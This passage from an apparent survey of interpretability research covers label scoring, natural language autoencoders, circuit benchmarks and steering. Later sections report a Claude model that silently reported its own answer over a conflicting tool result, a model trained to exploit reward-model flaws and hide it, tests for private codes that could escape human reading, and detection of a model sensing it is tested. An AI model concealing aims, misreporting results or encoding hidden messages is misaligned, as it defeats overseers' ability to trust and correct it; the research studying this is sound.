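Heap and colleagues found that labels for features of untrained networks can score about as well as those for trained ones, so an accurate label does not show that the network has learned a concept. A scorer may also do well without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for dictionary features. The site cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which therefore usually falls on the ninth token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 features, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, but a rule that only counts the marks, which avoids the least certain part of the reconstruction,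 scored 0.969.

Simulation has a similar weakness because it mixes strongly activating texts with random ones. If the test in the worked example above also included a second text of four tokens on which the neuron stayed at 0, predicting 1 throughout the first text and 0 throughout the second would give a correlation of about 0.52 without using any information about individual tokens. Bills and colleagues' data list the most strongly activating texts first. On 400 of their neurons, Chen found that predicting activity throughout the first five texts scored 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160.

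The language models did not necessarily use these shortcuts. They rarely followed the ninth-token rule in the few fuzzing questions where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also built a test from passages cut at random points, where position reveals almost nothing about the answer. One scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 using the real labels and 0.013 using labels shuffled between features, so the labels carried information. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the label.

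### The claim behind a label

The same word makes a different claim depending on how researchers test it. If the label is "years", a good score supports the following:

| Test | Claim |
|---|---|
| Simulation | The unit's activation rises and falls across the test texts roughly as someone would predict from the word "years" |
| Detection | The unit is active somewhere in passages that mention years, and inactive in other passages |
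| Fuzzing | The tokens that activate the unit are years |
| Ranking | The label predicts which passages activate the unit more strongly |
| Sentences written from the label | Sentences about years activate the unit more, on average, than unrelated sentences |
| Precision and recall | The unit is active on most years and on little else |
| Steering | Amplifying the unit moves the model's text towards years more recognisably than amplifying two random units |
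| Interchange intervention | Copying in the unit's value from a prompt about another year makes the model answer for that year |

Only the last two tests change anything inside the model. Feldhus and Kopf found that most automatic tests still leave the model unchanged, and they call for more interventions and for tests on unfamiliar or adversarial texts. Some newer methods give a polysemantic unit several labels instead of one. Researchers still lack a standard set of units with agreed labels for comparing methods, and they can't yet automatically describe an arbitrary circuit.

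## Models that put whole activations into words

A label describes one neuron or dictionary feature across many texts. Since 2024, researchers have also used language models to describe the whole activation at one position in one text. They don't have to choose units first, because a few sentences can mention several features. But such a description is harder to check because it applies to only one activation, while a label such as "years" can be tested on thousands of other texts.

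### From lists of tokens to free text

The simplest way to put an activation into words is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. It multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the model's final matrix, as vocabulary projection does with the direction of a single unit. Tuned versions first apply a correction learned for each layer. The result is a list of tokens ranked by how likely the activation already makes them to come next, but such a list can't express a thought like "the user may be a doctor".

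Researchers using Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) copy an activation into a second run of a language model, which then completes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". This takes no training if the same model produces and reads the activation (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*). For LatentQA, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the reading model. They gave it activations from conversations with a known property, such as an instruction to discuss quantum mechanics, and trained it to answer questions about that property. Researchers call a model trained to write about activations an activation verbalizer, or verbalizer for short.

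Karvonen and colleagues extended this training to more tasks, including predicting the surrounding text, and called the resulting models activation oracles. People can ask an oracle anything, but the question may suggest an answer. When researchers at Anthropic trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that improved versions still hallucinate frequently, though generally less when given more activations.

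### How a natural language autoencoder works

Training an oracle requires questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement by scoring each description on how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Their natural language autoencoder has the same overall form as a sparse autoencoder, but with a text in place of the list of feature strengths. It processes an activation in four steps:

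1. The target model, whose weights stay fixed, reads a text. Researchers take the activation h from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and rescale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, a modified copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation (scaled up again) in place of one token's vector. It writes a few short paragraphs, up to about 500 tokens.
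3. The reconstructor, a copy that keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, reads this text and produces a vector ĥ.
4. The squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² measures how far the result is from the original.

Researchers train the reconstructor by gradient descent on this error. They can't train the verbalizer this way, because it affects the error only through the words it samples. They use reinforcement learning instead, with the negative of the error as the reward. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely.

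An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because the target model never receives a middle-layer activation as an input token. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarized the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction improved. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it was after the warm start.

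The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average squared distance of activations from h̄ is 0.8 and the average squared error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.75. When an activation and its reconstruction both have length 1, a squared error of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine of 0.9 between them. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and the finished autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6–0.8.

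### An argument for trusting the text

Reconstruction suggests an argument that the descriptions are true:

- The reconstructor learns about the activation only through the text.
- It rebuilds most of the activation.
- The text must therefore carry most of the activation's information.
- What the text says is therefore what the activation represents.

People who treat a good reconstruction as evidence for a description rely on something like this argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not make it in this form, and they point out that the training objective does not require the text to be readable or semantically related to the activation.

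An FVE of 0.6–0.8 leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained, and the missing part may include the details a reader cares about. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, 3 or −3 for the topic of a text and 1 or −1 for a detail, with all combinations equally likely. The average squared distance from the mean is 9 + 1 = 10. If the text always gives the right topic but states the detail at random, the reconstructor does best by ignoring the stated detail and using 0 for that coordinate. The average squared error is then 1 and the FVE is 0.9. Leaving the detail out of the text would give the same FVE, so the score does not penalize inventing it. If the text were right about the detail 60% of the time, the FVE would rise only to 0.904.

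In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found this pattern in an autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as accurately as the general topic, so in many cases the verbalizer may have had no detail to report.

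Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, identified another gap in the objective, which can fail to reward correct information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A text that correctly says "horizontal" rules out the last two, but the first two have the same average as all four, (0, 0). The best single guess is therefore still (0, 0), so the verbalizer gets no reward for the information.

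### The reconstructor's own knowledge

The reconstructor receives only the text, but it has knowledge inherited from the target model. If the text mentions the annals of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the reconstructor can supply whatever the target model associates with them. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the text states everything the activation contains.

A verbalizer could also copy out the original input instead of describing the activation. The reconstructor consists of the target model's early layers, so it could compute much the same activation from the copied text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw explanations quote sentences from the input, but not often enough to dominate. The verbalizer cannot copy their longer training texts in full, because those texts exceed the 500-token limit.

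### Hidden codes and inherited style

Two models trained together could develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader would miss. To look for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or summarising the text in two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but these edits also remove information. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used paraphrases by a model that had no part in the training and also found no sign of a private code in one released autoencoder.

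These tests can detect codes that depend on phrasing or order, but they could miss a code made of false statements. If the reconstructor has learned that "mirror" stands for something else, a French translation with "miroir" may work just as well. In small models trained on invented stories and marketplace scenes, where the correct description was always known, Dingeto found codes made of false claims in all five standard training runs. With a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the share of these false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still affected it. Nobody has shown that such codes occur in the autoencoders for large models.

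The warm start also influences what explanations contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt for the summaries "deliberately leads the witness", because it asks what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a snippet. The prompt also asks for predictions about the next words and a final comment on the last token. The style of the summaries persists through training, so when an explanation describes what the model predicts next, the activation may determine which prediction is described, but the explanation includes a prediction partly because of the prompt. Lek and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which different starting points led to similar reconstruction accuracy but explanations that differed in plausibility.

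### Identifying an activation and describing it truly

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to the last step of the argument. Reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to recover the activation. Even a false description without hidden codes can pass this test if it distinguishes the activation from others, as a fingerprint distinguishes people without describing them.

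Denamganaï measured the difference by turning texts into vectors with the reconstructor and checking which vector was closest to the true activation. The verbalizer's explanation of that activation was closer than explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It was closer than versions of itself with one claim changed to something false in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7%, which is too close to 50% to rule out chance. Denamganaï also treated the verbalizer's original explanation as true, so some comparisons may have been between two false texts.

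Interventions can provide evidence beyond what reconstruction provides. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the explanations at one token of the system prompt to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. They passed the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the resulting vectors. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. Since the edit only reversed the reward, the researchers argue that the explanation captured a belief that comes before the choice of number.

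Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but argue that it need not be a belief. It could instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output, and steering would have the same effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model's behaviour changes with small details of the prompt, and they apparently could not reproduce the result through Anthropic's public interface.

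### Confabulated details

A confabulation is a specific false claim in a generated explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied confabulations about the input text, which are the easiest to check. They ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the claims from each explanation and check them against the text. The verbalizers made false claims at a substantial rate, and that rate stayed roughly flat during training.

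Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text's subject. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in explanations of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic advises reading explanations for their themes and confirming findings by independent methods.

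Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, the explanations mentioned that language long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This pattern led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found training data of this kind.

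The reconstructor is only slightly useful for checking individual claims. On average, deleting true claims from an explanation increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but the results were noisy. Deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated false one, perhaps because a wrong name from the right period, for example, still helps the reconstructor find the right topic.

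Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and got a less favourable result. As reconstruction improved, the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing faults both rose. They also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. One judge, a language model, answered questions using only the explanations, and another compared each claim with the source text.

| Target model | Correct answers about the text | Correct choice among ten continuations | Claims the text contradicts or does not support |
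|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The explanations were informative even though most of their claims lacked support. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation included names such as "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader could tell from it that the passage gave someone's real name, but would get the name wrong.

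The last column may overstate the problem, because a correct report of something the model had inferred would count as unsupported if the text did not imply it. Differences in the models, or in how each team judged claims, may also explain why the rate stayed flat in one study and rose in the other. But neither study found that training for better reconstruction made false claims less common.

Changing the training objective can help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims and penalized false ones during 50 extra training steps. This substantially improved the accuracy of claims that a judge could check against the text. When they used the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. Lek and colleagues instead trained the reconstructor to use the explanation to remove noise from an activation.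 In the example with four directions, the word "horizontal" would then help by ruling out some vectors that the noisy activation leaves possible. Their method kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

### Privileged information

Even when a verbalizer's description is true, the verbalizer might have recovered the input text from the activation and answered from its own knowledge, as anyone with the text could. Li and colleagues therefore ask whether verbalizers convey privileged information, meaning information that people can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

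Their first test used questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. Llama-3.1-8B answered 64% correctly from the text alone. A verbalizer trained on LatentQA also averaged 64% from activations, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from activations and answered the questions from its reconstructions. This worked about as well as the LatentQA verbalizer on most tasks. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a verbalizer's answers come from knowledge stored in the target model.

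In a stricter test, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up attributes and taught the facts to the target model but not to the verbalizer. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes. In another version, they shuffled realistic attributes between people, so that a person's name no longer hinted at, say, their country. The verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, which suggests it was guessing from the names.

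They also reversed the test by training the verbalizer, but not the target model, on facts about invented people. After LatentQA training, the verbalizer answered 12–45% of the questions correctly. Guessing could account for part of this score, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

These experiments tested Patchscopes and LatentQA on models with about 8 billion parameters, before natural language autoencoders existed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that their verbalizer is less able to add its own inferences because it receives a single activation instead of the whole text. They concede that it could still add them in principle, and that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all their tests of informativeness.

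### Tests where the text is not enough

Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom works at Anthropic, looked for information that a model uses but reports poorly. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. They tried 32 ways of asking, and in almost all of them the model was more accurate when it read explanations of its activations than when it read the text itself.

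This partly answers Li and colleagues, because recovering the text and asking the original model about it would not have produced such good answers. But the verbalizer is a trained copy of that model and may have learned to draw the inference itself. The text also contained enough information for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer much more accurately from the text alone.

Other researchers used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to twelve such models, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The secret word appeared in the explanations at 14–27% of positions. The verbalizers had been built for the original models, so they had not learned the secret words in training, though they might have inferred them from the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation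 Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave a verbalizer the difference between the activations of one of these models and its original, and recovered the word for most of the models they tested. If both models read the same text, the subtraction should cancel much of the text's contribution, so inference from the hints is a less likely explanation.

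The results are worse for predicting behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave a language model a transcript and asked it to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter the target model's behaviour. The predictor could also request explanations of up to 32 token positions at a time. Bazzani and Mossing report that neither natural language autoencoders nor the other activation-based tools improved on predictions from the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

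More training does not necessarily solve these problems. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every score rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but explanations became less likely to reveal a book's period or a plausible method for a maths problem. The researchers suspect that this information does little for reconstruction, so the verbalizer replaces it with details that help more.

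## The three descriptions compared on the same computations

Researchers have described a few computations in Anthropic's Claude models in more than one of these three ways. Comparing the descriptions can show whether they agree and what each one leaves out.

### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet. Given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for words that rhyme with "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted "rabbit" as the final word. The researchers had expected the model, which writes one token at a time, to improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only when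 it reached the last word.

Each of these features has a direction, so the researchers could turn the feature up or down. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature found in another poem. This changed the last word only when they intervened at the line break. They then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. It often wrote a line that led up to the word. In a poem about boxes of books, for example, it wrote that the stories made the pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit".

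The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, so an ordinary label for it would be "green". Researchers can call it a plan only because they know where it is active and what it affects later, which the direction alone would not have revealed. In the graph for "like", an earlier word in the line, the "rabbit" features promote comparisons, so the planned word also helps to choose the words before it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a transition that suited "habit".

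However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. A graph that shows no planned word is therefore weak evidence that the model did not plan.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet with Claude Opus 4.6 and a natural language autoencoder. At the line break, the description mentioned a verse about a rabbit and proposed endings such as "a greedy rabbit". It also quoted lines that were not in the prompt. The researchers tested the description by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then steered the model at the line break with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions, as in their test with odd and even numbers. With strong enough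 steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is weaker evidence of planning than the experiments on Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the added vector may simply have made "mouse" and "house" more likely, because the edited description contained those words. Neither word rhymes with "grab it", so the edit did not give the model a new rhyme for the first line.

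The layer also matters. When the researchers replaced the whole activation in Opus 4.6 with one rebuilt from the edited text, the model's behaviour didn't change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where they used an autoencoder trained at the layer where the earlier study had found the plan. They used the circuit to choose where to read and edit the activation, which they could not have done from the text alone.

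### Reporting 491 when the tool returned 492

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, a user gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to run code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model had been told that the user could not see the tool's output and that it should report results accurately, but it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

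The answer alone does not show whether the model overlooked the tool's result, distrusted it or meant to mislead the user. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that answer. The descriptions also mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

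They checked the first part of this account with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem, before the tool returned anything. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. The model attended to both when it wrote its answer, but more strongly to the features on the original problem.

The graph is good evidence for a precomputed answer because the researchers obtained it by a different method from the text. It provides much less evidence about deception because the features they reported concern only numbers. Their conclusion about the model's intentions still depends on the assumption that the verbalizer would have mentioned any plan to deceive. Verbalizers can leave out information that does little for reconstruction, so the lack of any mention of such a plan does not rule one out. The graph also holds attention fixed,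 so it can't explain why the model attended more strongly to its own answer.

A probe for numbers ending in 91 could have shown that the answer was available early, but not that the model used it. A more direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" features and see whether the model then outputs 492.

### Adding 36 and 59

Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. The attribution graph in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* has two main paths from the numbers to the answer:

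- An approximate path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and activates a feature for sums near 92.
- A last-digit path combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the correct answer. (The helical number codes that researchers have found in other models could support a similar division, since a circle of period 10 gives the last digit.)

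When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, its reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the sum alone, and no step for carrying. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition in different ways. Training on text teaches it to imitate the explanations people write, but those explanations need not describe the method it learned for adding.

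This explanation came from the model's ordinary output, whereas those for the rhyme and the tool came from a verbalizer that read activations. Either kind can be fluent but wrong, but here the researchers could check the explanation against the graph.

Individual features provide information that one graph can't. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in astronomical tables and academic citations. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and adding 36 to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998. So the label "6 + 9" describes a function that the model also uses outside sums written with a plus sign.

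Interventions on the original sum matched the graph less closely. When researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

A graph of one prompt does not show that a model never carries. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested the carrying algorithm directly in two other models. They ran each model on 17 + 25 and replaced the part of the activation thought to hold the carry with the same part from 30 + 47. Nothing is carried in the second sum, so a model that uses the carrying algorithm should now answer 32 instead of 42. Over many such pairs, the models' answers matched the algorithm's prediction 65% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B and 44% of the time in Gemma-2 2B, using the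 best search method and layer. Carrying is at most a partial description of how these models add, unless the carry is held somewhere they did not search.

### Locating circuits and variables

Case studies show what a method can do when it works well. Benchmarks compare methods on the same tasks and metrics, including on examples that weren't chosen for looking promising. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims at useful safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand the mechanism completely. Most benchmarks are closer to the pragmatic goal, but MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests whether methods find the right parts of a mechanism.

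One half of MIB compares ways of finding circuits. The tasks are identifying an indirect object, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. For a circuit C, Mueller and colleagues calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the output favours the correct answer over the answer that would be correct for a second, contrasting input. N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If m is 4 for the whole network, −4 with everything ablated and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75.

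A method could look better because a researcher chose a convenient circuit size, so the benchmark measures faithfulness at sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections. One score is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, so lower is better. Including too many helpful parts can therefore hurt the score as much as leaving some out.

The best method overall was a form of attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many connections from gradients instead of patching them one by one. On the indirect-object task, its circuits scored between 0.01 and 0.04 across four models, compared with 0.69 to 0.75 for random circuits (lower scores mean a closer match to the model). On the harder science questions, its circuits matched Llama-3.1 less closely, with a score of 0.22.

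Attribution patching only approximates exact patching, but exact patching of every connection did not always give the best results. Exact patching scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this method because it is slow. It also measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

The other half of MIB tests whether methods can find a variable in an activation. In the multiple-choice tasks, the hypothesis is that the model first computes the position of the correct choice and then retrieves its letter. Suppose the base question has the choices A, B, C and D, and the source question has W, X, Y and Z, with the second choice correct. Copying the position from the source question into the base question should produce B, and copying the letter should produce X.

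The table gives the share of correct predictions on the easier science questions at the best layer, with the average over layers in brackets.

| Unit | Position, Gemma-2 | Position, Llama-3.1 | Letter, Gemma-2 | Letter, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace from distributed alignment search | 88% (76%) | 84% (74%) | 94% (88%) | 99% (88%) |
| Single entries of the activation | 80% (63%) | 82% (69%) | 99% (82%) | 100% (85%) |
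| Principal components | 81% (64%) | 83% (72%) | 98% (78%) | 100% (84%) |
| Dictionary features | 70% (54%) | 67% (55%) | 89% (70%) | 94% (74%) |

Distributed alignment search had the highest averages, but it learns its directions from the hypothesis being tested. The other units existed before the researchers chose a hypothesis, which they used only to select among those units. Among these units, the dictionary features did worse than the unprocessed entries of the activation. A dictionary can describe an activation in readable parts without isolating a variable needed for a particular task.

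Teams later submitted improved methods to a competition based on the benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several circuit-finding methods helped, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. Methods that used non-linear functions were substantially better at finding variables. Some variables may not be stored linearly, but a flexible function can also compute a variable itself rather than find it in the network, as Sutter and colleagues showed with untrained models. A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean that a method describes the network better.

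### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared interpretability methods with ordinary ways of controlling a language model. It used 500 concepts, drawn from existing labels of dictionary features, for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it, and the researchers paired these with texts that did not. Methods that needed training data received 144 examples per concept. The detection test also included difficult cases in which a related word appeared with another meaning.

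For steering, a judge gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The final score was their harmonic mean, which heavily penalises any low score. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the final score 0. A method therefore can't score well just by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" in reply to every question.

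| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
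| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Simple baselines did better than dictionary features at both tasks. A difference-of-means vector detected concepts as well as any other method tested. Prompting was the best way to steer, and its lead grew on the larger model. Choosing dictionary features using labelled examples, instead of the features' text descriptions, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the problem was that the descriptions matched the features poorly. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the poor result to descriptions that cover single tokens and miss more abstract ideas.

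Counting words detected concepts almost as well as the better-chosen features did. The artificial texts evidently contained many obvious verbal clues, so the detection results may not hold for subtler concepts. The steering results are harder to explain this way. Linear probes detected concepts about as well as differences of means but steered much less well, which fits the distinction between the direction used to read a property and the one used to write it.

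Two other negative results from 2025 concern detection. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes on dictionary features and found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes, even when training examples were scarce or mislabelled. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests and found that dictionary features did worse than ordinary linear probes. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

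The evidence on steering has since become less clear. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled dictionary features with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench. They also found that good steering may not require a very sparse dictionary. Their results support the view that Wu and colleagues tested poorly chosen features rather than exposed a limit of dictionaries. But prompting beat LoRA at every layer in the original comparison, so a method that only matches LoRA would still trail prompting. The supervision also removes some of the practical advantage of learning a dictionary without labelled examples.

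Anyone who already knows which concept to look for should therefore probably start with a prompt or a difference of means. All the baselines in AxBench require that knowledge. Dictionaries, attribution graphs and verbalizers are meant partly for cases where nobody knows what to look for.

### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such a case in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It first learned about 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so.

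The auditor was another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested with different sets of tools. It succeeded if it discovered that the target knew about the flaws and was exploiting them. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found that descriptions of the target's activations mentioned known biases of reward models.

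Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, whatever other tools they were combined with. They had features for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the bias of reward models in general. Both kinds of autoencoder were trained on generic text that did not include the invented documents. In earlier work, a sparse autoencoder had helped an auditor only when the autoencoder's training data included those documents.

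The comparison favours the verbalizer because it began as a copy of the target and may have drawn on its own knowledge of the fictitious study instead of reading it from an activation. Either source can help an auditor expose a hidden aim, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that the text describes what was in the activation. The researchers had also adjusted the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, and checked those rules against their own judgement of 22 reports.

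Simpler methods sometimes did as well as the natural language autoencoder. When the auditor could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it often searched for "reward model" and found the fictitious study almost at once, and the autoencoder gave no benefit. The autoencoder also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found. It mainly helped them connect one behaviour with its cause. Explanations from an autoencoder trained at a later layer did not mention reward models.

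Researchers can also use these descriptions to check whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for 50 randomly chosen tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model's output never mentioned a test. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

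They validated this measure with a direction, which provided an independent check on the words. The direction was a difference-of-means vector made from one prompt that mentioned testing and a matching prompt that did not. Steering towards awareness of testing raised the number of flagged transcripts in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.

A simpler alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. The researchers object that the model could draw new conclusions from the whole transcript or answer dishonestly. These concerns are reasonable, but the researchers offer no comparison showing that the autoencoder does better.

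### The vocabularies side by side

The methods also differ in how much compute and human time they take. A difference of means takes little enough compute to be practical for thousands of concepts. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a successful attribution graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, though checking it takes longer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens.

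| | Feature directions | Circuits | Natural-language concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A vector in activation space, or a subspace of several dimensions | Components or features and the connections between them | A label for one unit, or a text about one activation |
| Claim made | The strength of the activation along the vector measures a property | These parts, connected in this way, produce the behaviour | The words correctly describe what a unit responds to or does, or what an activation represents |
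| Standard test | Read the property from new examples, then remove or add the vector | Ablate everything else, then swap internal values and predict the new output | Predict activations from the label, or rebuild an activation from the text; check claims against other evidence |
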